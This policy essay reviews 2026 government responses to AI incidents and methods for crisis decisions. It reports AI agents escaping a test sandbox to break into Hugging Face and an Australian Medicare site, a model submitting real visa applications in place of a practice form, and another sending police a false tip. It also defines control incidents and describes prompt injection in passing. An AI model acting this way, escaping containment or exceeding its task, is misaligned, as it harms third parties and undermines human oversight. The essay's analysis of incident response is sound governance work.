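While the controls were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it said it had shown the government what the model could do and would first offer the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

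Limiting GPT-5.6 to selected partners was a better way to handle a similar worry. Nobody was relying on the model yet, so the limit interrupted no one's work, and OpenAI could choose partners without checking the nationality of millions of users. Officials also had time to examine the model before the public could use it.

But the government had just shown what it could do to a company that refused. A person familiar with the Anthropic order had already told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government, but did not say how anyone would measure that level. So OpenAI could cooperate and still not know what would count as safe enough for a full release.

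## Government responses to AI incidents from July to December 2026

The June export order dealt with a danger that had not yet caused any known harm. From July onwards, governments had to respond to things AI systems had done, or that people had done with them. This section distinguishes containment, which stops the immediate harm, from policy, which changes what companies and departments must do afterwards. Britain acted within hours to contain an attack. New policy took between four days and 14 weeks, and most of it placed no binding duty on AI developers.

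| Response | How long it took | Who produced it | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain takes benefits services offline | The same evening | The Department for Work and Pensions, using a rehearsed plan | Closing online services until engineers could restore them safely |
| Britain announces reviews and a cabinet committee | Four days after the attack | The prime minister and his office | Departments had to examine their own defences. |
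| White House accord | About 11 weeks after the Hugging Face breach | The White House and six companies | Voluntary controls and audits |
| American demand for immediate disclosure | Soon after Anthropic disclosed several incidents | The White House's Super Intelligence Force | Reports from developers, though no federal law clearly compels them |
| European investigation of OpenAI | About 13 weeks after the Hugging Face breach | The European Union's AI Office | Compliance with a reporting duty whose scope is in dispute |
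| American incident practices | About 14 weeks after the Hugging Face breach | Three federal agencies | Nothing binding |

None of these cases was a mass-casualty emergency. The Hugging Face breach didn't kill or injure anyone, Britain kept paying pensions throughout, and American officials had months to prepare their guidance. The cases are evidence of how governments act when a late or mistaken decision would do fairly little harm.

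### From the Hugging Face breach to the Super Intelligence Force

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents had escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A government trying to act in the first few days might not have known which developer to call.

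*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI then published its findings and let outside researchers investigate. In the voluntary White House accord that followed on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised four layers of controls and audits.

Eleven weeks was long enough to draft a stronger accord, so its weakness was probably a political choice. Earlier in September, President Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

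In October Anthropic disclosed several incidents of its own. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which the company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, and the department processed none of them.

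The White House had just set up its Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). The Force soon told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, but it had not yet decided how they should do so. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents.

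The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents.

### Control incidents and near-misses

The practices introduced two federal definitions, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes. A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures their operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

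"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. The definition therefore excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. It also distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's network without instructions causes both.

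| Event | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model submits real visa applications. | Probably a control incident | Nobody told it to leave the practice form. |
| An agent reads a web page with hidden orders to send out files, and obeys. (invented) | Cybersecurity incident | An attacker gave the instruction. |
| Criminals direct a model to attack a ministry. (invented) | Cybersecurity incident | The model did what its users asked. |
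| An agent starts looking for a way onto the internet, and an engineer finds and closes an open route before the agent does. (invented) | Probably a near-miss | The agent would foreseeably have got out. |

As Hoefer points out, an event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer. This makes the definition useful for learning from failures, because a company can report one before it harms anyone. Several near-misses of the same kind might also show that a safeguard is weak, even if each would look like a fluke on its own.

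The distinction is less useful in the first hours of an emergency. To show that nobody instructed an agent, investigators have to search the records of what its operator asked for and what it read, and the developer usually holds those records. The victims need much the same help either way. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote mainly for the laboratories and left out the organisations that the laboratories' agents break into. He sells security to such organisations, but he is right about the intended audience.

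The practices do help a cabinet decide how to stop a system without destroying the evidence and when to restart it. The agencies advise developers to shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones, while preserving the model's weights, reasoning and logs as far as investigators need them. Before a restart, they advise developers to rebuild the system from a version known to be sound and verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. A minister could put this advice into an emergency order instead of having to devise rules during the crisis.

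### Work that began before July

The Super Intelligence Force is very unlikely to have produced the practices, because the agencies published them one day after its first formal meeting and 12 days after Trump announced the force. The agencies had been working on the subject for much longer, but it is unclear when they began drafting this document.

The basic method came from NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents. The slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, May 2026) trace the guide's ancestry to 1991 and date its latest edition to 2025. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended adding AI to existing incident response procedures. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted that recommendation in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, about two months before the Hugging Face breach.

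More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST published its report on the workshop after the practices, but the report still includes plans for a voluntary document on agents that act outside their task during training and testing, and for the expert group that had already commented on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST staff therefore probably wrote at least part of the report before October, with the practices already in mind.

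The summer's incidents may have made the work more urgent or narrowed its subject to escapes from testing. The agencies produced a technical standard within 14 weeks of the breach, but they were building on an established guide, a presidential instruction to extend it and a recent meeting of specialists. A government without these could not expect to write something similar in a few days.

### Nobody has to comply

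Critics of the American approach object that it leaves companies to police themselves. Fischer and Presta point out that developers decide how, when and what to report, because no federal law clearly requires them to report an agent's escape. The practices do not change this, because they are voluntary and no agency is responsible for checking whether companies follow them. Under them, a company should start or resume a run only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, so each company sets its own threshold.

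Some states have firmer rules. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours of discovery if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. But all three states define a critical incident narrowly, and Fischer and Presta find that no escape so far has clearly met the definition, so these deadlines may not apply to similar incidents.

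The European Union has the AI Act and an AI Office to enforce it, but still has trouble defining which incidents companies must report. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation in October. Yet it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. The AI Act defines serious incidents in terms of death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The European Commission has advised that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its advice isn't binding.

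The American practices may gain some indirect force, as National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. Courts and insurers could then penalize careless developers after an incident, but officials still would not know on the first day whether they could demand a company's logs.

Developers also received inconsistent messages. The Force told them that they "must" disclose incidents, while the agencies called disclosure to NIST and the NSA voluntary unless another law applied. Reports of ordinary cyberattacks may have to go to CISA, and Michael was still designing a further channel, so a company that wanted to cooperate fully might not have known whom to contact first. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that a Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

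### A rehearsed shutdown in Britain

The Department for Work and Pensions pays Britain's state pension and most of its working-age benefits. On the evening of Thursday 26 November it detected unusual activity on its systems and took many of its online services down as a precaution. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that by Saturday the department had confirmed an attempt to gain unauthorised access.

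The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that officials had followed a "well-rehearsed plan", according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. The claim reflects well on his government, which has not shown how closely the rehearsal matched the attack. But the shutdown on the same evening is consistent with his account and with the earlier evidence that exercises help most when they produce something officials can use.

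The shutdown was a good interim measure in several respects. It was reversible, and the department kept making about 2.5 million regular payments a day. The department also brought in 600 extra staff to answer phones, promised to backdate delayed claims where appropriate, and said it would not penalise people who missed appointments or could not update their details because of the attack. These steps reduced the harm to claimants from each day offline, which gave engineers more time to investigate.

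Millions of people still lost access to their accounts. In ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio praises the department's speed but says that such shutdowns are often a sign of limited ability to contain an intrusion. An organisation that cannot tell how far an intruder has got may have to disconnect everything. On this view, the rehearsed plan partly made up for officials' inability to isolate the affected part of the network.

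Restoring the services took much longer than closing them. The Department for Work and Pensions brought the online platform for Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, back on Wednesday 2 December. According to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*, people making new claims still could not prove their identity online, and the department gave no timetable for the other services. The department's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* says that moving too fast could create a much bigger risk for customers.

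By 3 December the government had not named an attacker or published the method of attack. The department had found no evidence that customers' data had been lost, but it was still investigating whether anyone had seen or removed information. It had not estimated the attack's cost to the department, according to a minister's written answer (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

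### How sure ministers were about AI

The department was careful with its first descriptions, calling the event a "cyber incident" on Friday and an attack on Saturday, once it had confirmed that the cause was not accidental. LBC's *DWP cyber incident 'probably an attack', former UK technology chief says* reports that David Knott, a former head of government technology, suspected an attack from the start but praised the government for sticking to the evidence.

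On Monday 30 November Burnham was less careful about AI's role. According to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, he first told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" an "AI-enabled" attack. Downing Street said in a written statement that day only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI had enabled it. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the department, told the Commons that he and his colleagues "believe" AI tools enabled the attack.

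The public evidence supports only the softer wording. The government did not say which agency had made the assessment, or whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack by itself. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI involvement, since ordinary automated programs also work much faster than people. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding. Investigators may have better evidence that they have not published.

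There was some reason to suspect AI. Burnham said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, although some of the increase may have come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI. The centre also found that these attacks exploited familiar weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than earlier ones.

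If that was true of this attack too, whether AI was involved made little difference to containment, because officials had to disconnect the services, find the weakness and repair it either way. It would matter much more if an agent had acted without instructions, because somebody would then have to find out where it was running and whether it had copied itself. Burnham's phrase "AI-enabled" covers both possibilities, so the prime minister could sound certain without knowing whether a person had directed the attack, which mattered most for policy.

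### What Britain announced after four days

On Monday, Burnham's government announced three inquiries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, asked the department for an expert-led review of lessons for the rest of government, and asked the country's most senior civil servant to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

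The reviews were sensible because better defences would help regardless of who had attacked or what tools they had used, but it is less clear how much the reviews added. Martin could not tell how the urgent investigation differed from the normal procedure after an attack on the government. He also noted that a government plan published in January had already admitted that Whitehall's approach to its own cybersecurity had failed. Another review may find better evidence of a problem the government already knew about.

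Most of the wider policy was also in progress before the attack. Ministers already had a bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. They had also repeatedly delayed a national cyber plan, which they now promised for 9 December. The bill did not settle whether its rules should cover government services. Ministers responded to the attack, which hit the government's largest spending department, by offering an amendment that would commit them to reviewing the question.

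Burnham also called for an international agreement on AI, including human control over AI systems and quick reporting by developers. He was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Byrne (2026) writes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that he and other MPs had set out many of the same principles in a report published two weeks earlier.

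The letter and the attack concerned different problems. An agreement to keep AI under human control might do little to stop criminals from using widely available tools against old software. One of Burnham's aims was to keep AI out of the hands of "bad actors", but he gave little detail on how countries would do it. The attack gave him an occasion to announce a broader policy. This is common after a crisis and can be useful, but the announcement shouldn't be taken as evidence that ministers designed the policy in four days.

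The new committee may matter more than the announcements. In July, Burnham had closed the government's technology department and put a single AI minister in the cabinet. The opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, criticised the closure (LBC, *Badenoch criticises move to close department*). Burnham now admitted that he had needed persuading to appoint the minister, and said he was extremely relieved that he had. Because the prime minister chaired it, the committee could settle disputes between departments or become a bottleneck, but by early December there was no record of its decisions.

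### What Australia learned, and when

Britain discovered the attack on its systems within hours, but Australia learned only from OpenAI that one of the company's agents had broken into a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. According to a Mitiga executive, the email came 84 days after the breach.

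These figures imply that OpenAI took roughly 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and then about another month to tell the government. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened only the second delay, so Australia would still have waited about eight weeks to be told. OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own investigation first.

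One of Anthropic's models caused a similar problem for the police in Philadelphia when it sent them a false tip about a homicide on 18 July. Anthropic did not detect this for 72 days, and then told the police in early October. Almost all of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, so better monitoring would have helped far more than a stricter reporting rule.

Australia learned of the Medicare breach too late for officials to make the kind of quick decision that crisis planners rehearse. Officials could still check whether the agent had left anything behind, but they needed OpenAI to explain what the agent had been trying to do and whether similar agents had gone elsewhere. OpenAI had an interest in how serious the breach appeared.

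Governments can reduce but not eliminate their dependence on AI developers for evidence about incidents. A government's own server logs can show which pages an agent opened and which files it copied, if officials keep the logs long enough and the agent cannot alter them. To learn why the agent acted or what instructions it had received, investigators need the developer's records, such as those that OpenAI let outside researchers examine after the Hugging Face breach. That investigation was a better check than OpenAI's word alone, but it still depended on the company's cooperation.

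Legal risk gives companies a reason to withhold information. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, would be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. National Law Review advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct their investigations, so that they can keep the findings confidential where the law allows. If a developer follows that advice on the first day, ministers may have to negotiate for the facts before they can start deciding what to do.

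## Tests of methods that protect decisions from pressure

A government can choose how its ministers and officials deliberate, even though it cannot control how soon a developer hands over its records. Researchers have proposed several ways to improve this deliberation. They have tested some in randomised experiments, while the evidence for others comes from a few historical cases.

### Appointed critics and sincere dissent

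A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against its favoured plan. The method addresses two of the seven symptoms of defective decision-making: ignoring the risks of the preferred option and taking in information selectively. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, the critic must also propose a rival plan.

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. The experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles* had a similar result for teams, but teams with an advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in 25 groups. Devil's advocacy led to better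 assumptions, but the groups took longer to plan.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed critic could replace someone who really disagrees. She describes her first test in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants, who all favoured a low sum, discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. They read scripted messages in which one supposed member sometimes argued for a high sum. Some participants thought this was the member's real opinion, and others thought the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were identical, but only participants who believed the dissent was sincere considered both sides evenly. Those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

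Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who everyone knew agreed with the position she argued. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the advocates. Asking someone to play the critic seems to have removed the benefit of dissent.

These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared a devil's advocate with no advocate, while Nemeth compared an advocate with a real opponent. Nemeth also counted thoughts and solutions, and a group can have many ideas and still choose badly. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied a more realistic sample of 201 employees and managers. They found that real disagreement did more than an appointed advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for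 information that supported the option they already favoured.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether real disagreement leads to correct answers. They asked groups of three students to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. A group could find the right answer only by pooling what its members knew. Agencies would be in the same position after an AI incident if the police, the developer and the hosting firm each held a different part of the evidence.

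| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned more of the information they had. In the earlier model of delay, with a loss of 0.5 an hour, those 11 extra minutes would add a loss of about 0.1, compared with a loss of 100 from a wrong choice.

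An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement, though it produced less of it. The students in the pilot experiment knew that one candidate was clearly best, but ministers wouldn't know that about their options. The students also had no strict deadline and faced no threat. The experiment therefore tested a fault that groups show under ordinary conditions, and we don't know how much disagreement would help a frightened cabinet whose junior members had become more inclined to defer.

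A prime minister can't order people to disagree sincerely, but officials can find those who already do by asking each adviser for a short written view before the meeting. They could then make sure that people with different answers attend. In Dublin in 2008 this would have meant inviting McDonagh in from next door. An appointed critic is a reasonable fallback if everyone agrees, although *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites research suggesting that the role can make the group less accepting of the person who holds it. It would be safer to appoint somebody whose career does not depend on the others in the room.

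A devil's advocate may be more useful when the government reviews its first decision. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups that disagreed at the start and had a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist with a losing choice. A cabinet could use the same combination when it decides whether to extend an emergency ban.

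Groups also need to connect the viewpoints that disagreement brings out. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues found in *Group-level integrative complexity* that dissent helped student groups distinguish different viewpoints, and that stopping to recap the discussion step by step helped them connect those viewpoints. The study had only 12 groups in each condition, so the result needs repeating, but a chairman can easily try such recaps.

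### Multiple advocacy

The quality of debate in a single meeting depends on who attends and what they know. The American political scientist Alexander George wanted to organise a president's advisers so that serious debate would happen regularly. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) proposed that the president should have an advocate for every option worth considering and make up for differences in the resources the advocates need to argue well. A "custodian", a senior official who manages the debate without taking a side, would watch for faults in the process and correct them before they affect the decision.

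In an AI incident, the developer might send 20 engineers and a team of lawyers, while the regulator who wants to suspend the model has one specialist who has not seen the logs. If the minister invited both, she would hear two opinions, but the developer would be much better equipped to argue its case. Under George's system, the custodian would get the specialist access to the logs and help reading them before the minister heard either side.

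Destler (1972), in *Comment*, raised objections that still seem serious. George had defined the custodian's role carefully but said little about how the custodian would get the power to perform it. A custodian who tells the defence minister to share information needs the president's confidence, and a president who dislikes debate is unlikely to give it. Destler also stressed that officials keep shaping a policy after the president has decided, so a good debate does not guarantee that anyone will carry out the decision. He quoted Theodore Sorensen's observation that a president who chooses between pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers, and will hesitate to overrule a cabinet member who has staked his prestige on the answer.

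The evidence for multiple advocacy is historical. *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) describes a comparison of two decisions about Vietnam. In 1954 President Eisenhower had advisers with different views debate in front of him, and decided not to send ground troops. In 1965 President Johnson discouraged debate and escalated the war. The contrast fits George's argument, but the two presidents faced different situations, and both had far more than a few hours to decide. Hindsight bias may also affect how historians judge Johnson's process.

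The same arrangement may not suit every leader. Pfiffner cites research by Kowert suggesting that Eisenhower worked well with conflicting advice, while Reagan was more comfortable with consensus among a few advisers. Mitchell observes that presidents rarely change an advisory system once it is in place. A prime minister who has relied on three aides for two years is unlikely to start holding open debates on the night of an AI incident.

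### Checklists for rare emergencies

Under stress, people forget steps they know well, and a checklist means they do not have to rely on memory. Operating theatres are a good place to test checklists, because some emergencies are common across a large hospital but rare for any one doctor.

*Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga and colleagues, 2013) tested 17 operating-room teams in 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team worked from memory in a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and used checklists in the other half. Every team did better with the checklists, and the overall share of critical steps missed was 6 per cent with them and 23 per cent without. After adjustment for learning, fatigue, and differences between hospitals and scenarios, the estimated reduction in the risk of missing a step was 72 per cent (95 per cent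 interval 58 to 82).

This trial provides the strongest evidence for any of the methods, and its participants worked in conditions close to a real emergency. But the patients were simulated and the researchers measured whether teams took the recommended steps, so the trial is evidence about process quality. The protocol *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites two other simulation studies with similar results. In one of them, omitted steps fell from 33 to 10 per cent.

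People also have to use the checklist. *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?* (Clebone, Klock and colleagues, 2025) notes that clinicians often do not use a checklist even when one is available, and suggests that unfamiliarity may be a reason. Length matters too. The Australian trial *Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance?* addressed the problem that emergency staff have no time to find and digest a complicated protocol. Officials would probably not use a 60-page government manual, just as the Irish central bank did not use its own.

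A checklist helps only if its writers already know which emergencies to expect, how people will recognise them and which steps usually work. Doctors know all three for cardiac arrest, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how to stop an AI system that is acting without instructions. If people misdiagnosed the emergency, a checklist would lead them to carry out the wrong steps more thoroughly, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they followed their procedure.

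The early tasks worth listing are those that would be useful whatever the cause turned out to be. Each depends on something officials must arrange beforehand.

| Task for the first hour | What must already exist |
|---|---|
| Have the developer and the hosting firm preserve their logs | Contacts who answer at night, and a legal power to insist |
| Find out which version was running and who can reach it | An up-to-date inventory of models and the products that use them |
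| Send the evidence to a second specialist | A contract, security clearance and a safe way to share files |
| Ask whether the developer can block one function alone | A control that the developer has built and tested |

Deciding whether to shut down a model that hospitals use requires judgement about the particular incident, so it does not belong on such a list. However, a list could include a reminder for ministers to ask about the hospitals.

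### Options drafted before the crisis

Officials can also prepare the decision itself, by drafting orders, checking their legality and identifying who would carry them out. This addresses the narrow search for options and the lack of plans for failure. No controlled trial has tested it on governments. The best evidence comes from cases such as South Korea's emergency approval of Covid-19 tests.

The earlier model gives a rough idea of how much good preparation helps. In its example where each hour of delay adds a loss of 0.5, the best delay was about 28 hours and the expected total loss was 24. If preparation cuts the initial chance of error from 40 to 20 per cent, the best delay falls to 14 hours and the expected total loss to 17.

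A ready plan can also do harm if people trust it too much. If ministers apply it at once and it fits the incident no better than a first guess, the expected cost is 40, which is higher than if they had no plan and took a day to think. Hermann and Dayton's cases of anticipated but urgent crises suggest that this danger is real.

One remedy is for officials to list, on the first page of every draft order, the facts that would make it the wrong choice. On an order to disconnect a developer's servers, they might write that it will not work if copies are running elsewhere, and name the person who can check. Officials should also draft several orders of different strength, so that ministers are not left with a single plan, as Germany's leaders were in 1914.

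### What a holding step is worth

An interim measure works on the cost of waiting. Suppose that ministers block the one function that attackers are using, and that this cuts the hourly loss from 0.5 to 0.1. Using the earlier formula, the best delay becomes

t = ln(0.05 × 100 × 0.4 / 0.1) / 0.05 = ln(20) / 0.05, or about 60 hours

By then the chance of error has fallen to 2 per cent, and the expected total cost is 8 instead of 24. If ministers kept to their original 28 hours, the cost would still fall to about 13.

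This leaves out the harm the step itself does. It may do some at once, such as the operations a hospital cancels when it loses a service, and some for every hour it lasts. If we call these H and h, and write L for the hourly loss that remains, the expected total cost is

H + (L + h)·t + C·p·e^(−kt)

| Situation | Best delay | Chance of error at that point | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
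| No holding step | 28 hours | 10% | 24 |
| The step does no harm | 60 hours | 2% | 8 |
| It does 5 units of harm at once | 60 hours | 2% | 13 |
| It does 0.2 units of harm an hour | 38 hours | 6% | 17 |
| It does 16 units of harm at once | 60 hours | 2% | 24 |
| It does no harm but makes learning five times slower | 139 hours | 10% | 24 |

With these numbers, a holding step is worth taking if it causes less than about 16 units of immediate harm. That harm does not affect how long ministers should wait before the final decision, because deciding sooner would not undo it. The more harm the step does each hour, the sooner they should decide, so a step that disrupts many people's work needs an earlier final decision than one few people notice.

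The last row of the table can apply to a shutdown that erases the model's working memory or stops engineers from watching what it does. Such a shutdown may cut both the harm and the speed of learning to a fifth, in which case it gains nothing and the crisis lasts almost six days instead of one. Learning can also slow down because people relax once the damage has stopped. Ministers go home, the developer's best engineers return to other work, and a measure intended for a weekend is still in force a month later.

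The model assumes that the step keeps the hourly loss low for as long as the step lasts. This may not hold, since the 1962 quarantine did not stop work on the missiles already in Cuba, and attackers who lose the use of one function may find another. Officials should therefore keep measuring the harm after taking the step and be ready to decide sooner if it rises.

### Reversible in law but not in effect

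A minister may suspend an AI model by order at eight in the evening and lift the order at eight the next morning. Lifting it restores the earlier legal position but does not undo what happened overnight. The developer's system may have overwritten its temporary logs, and a criminal who noticed the suspension may have moved to a model that anyone can run privately. A hospital may have postponed treatment, and some of the developer's customers may have signed with a competitor.

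All of these losses belong in H. If they total 20 units, the step in the example is worse than doing nothing, even though a lawyer could truthfully tell the minister it was fully reversible. The minister would learn more by asking the lawyer and the engineers what would still be different a week after the government lifted the order.

An announcement alone can have permanent effects, as it did with the Irish guarantee. Similarly, lifting the American controls on Anthropic's models did not remove the warning to other developers.

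Reversal may also be politically difficult. A minister who lifts a ban takes the blame if the next attack comes a day later, while people harmed by an unnecessary ban may never know it. An expiry date helps because the order ends unless somebody makes a case for extending it. The date has to allow time for the evidence to arrive, or ministers will renew the order knowing no more than when they issued it.

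### What a government could start within hours

A prime minister could adopt several of these methods on the night of a crisis. Collecting written views takes perhaps 15 minutes. Summarizing the discussion or appointing a critic takes even less preparation, and neither needs a new law. But these methods can bring out only what the people in the room already know. To challenge a developer's account of its own model, an adviser needs technical training and independent access to evidence, and a government has to hire that person long before the crisis.

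A holding step can take effect within hours if the developer agrees or an existing law allows it. Otherwise officials will use whatever power they have, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. A developer that has never built a way to block one function may be able to offer only a complete shutdown.

Checklists and draft orders save time in a crisis only because someone worked on them for months beforehand. They also go out of date quickly, since developers release new models and staff change jobs. If an office wrote an excellent list in January and then closed, by December ministers would have the wrong telephone numbers and an inventory of models that hardly anyone still used.

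Multiple advocacy takes the longest to establish. It needs a custodian with a staff, agencies that are used to sharing evidence, and a leader who has shown in ordinary decisions that people can disagree without losing influence. A government could practise it on routine questions about AI, such as which models its departments should buy. The same officials would then already know how to argue with each other in a crisis, when they had only a few hours.
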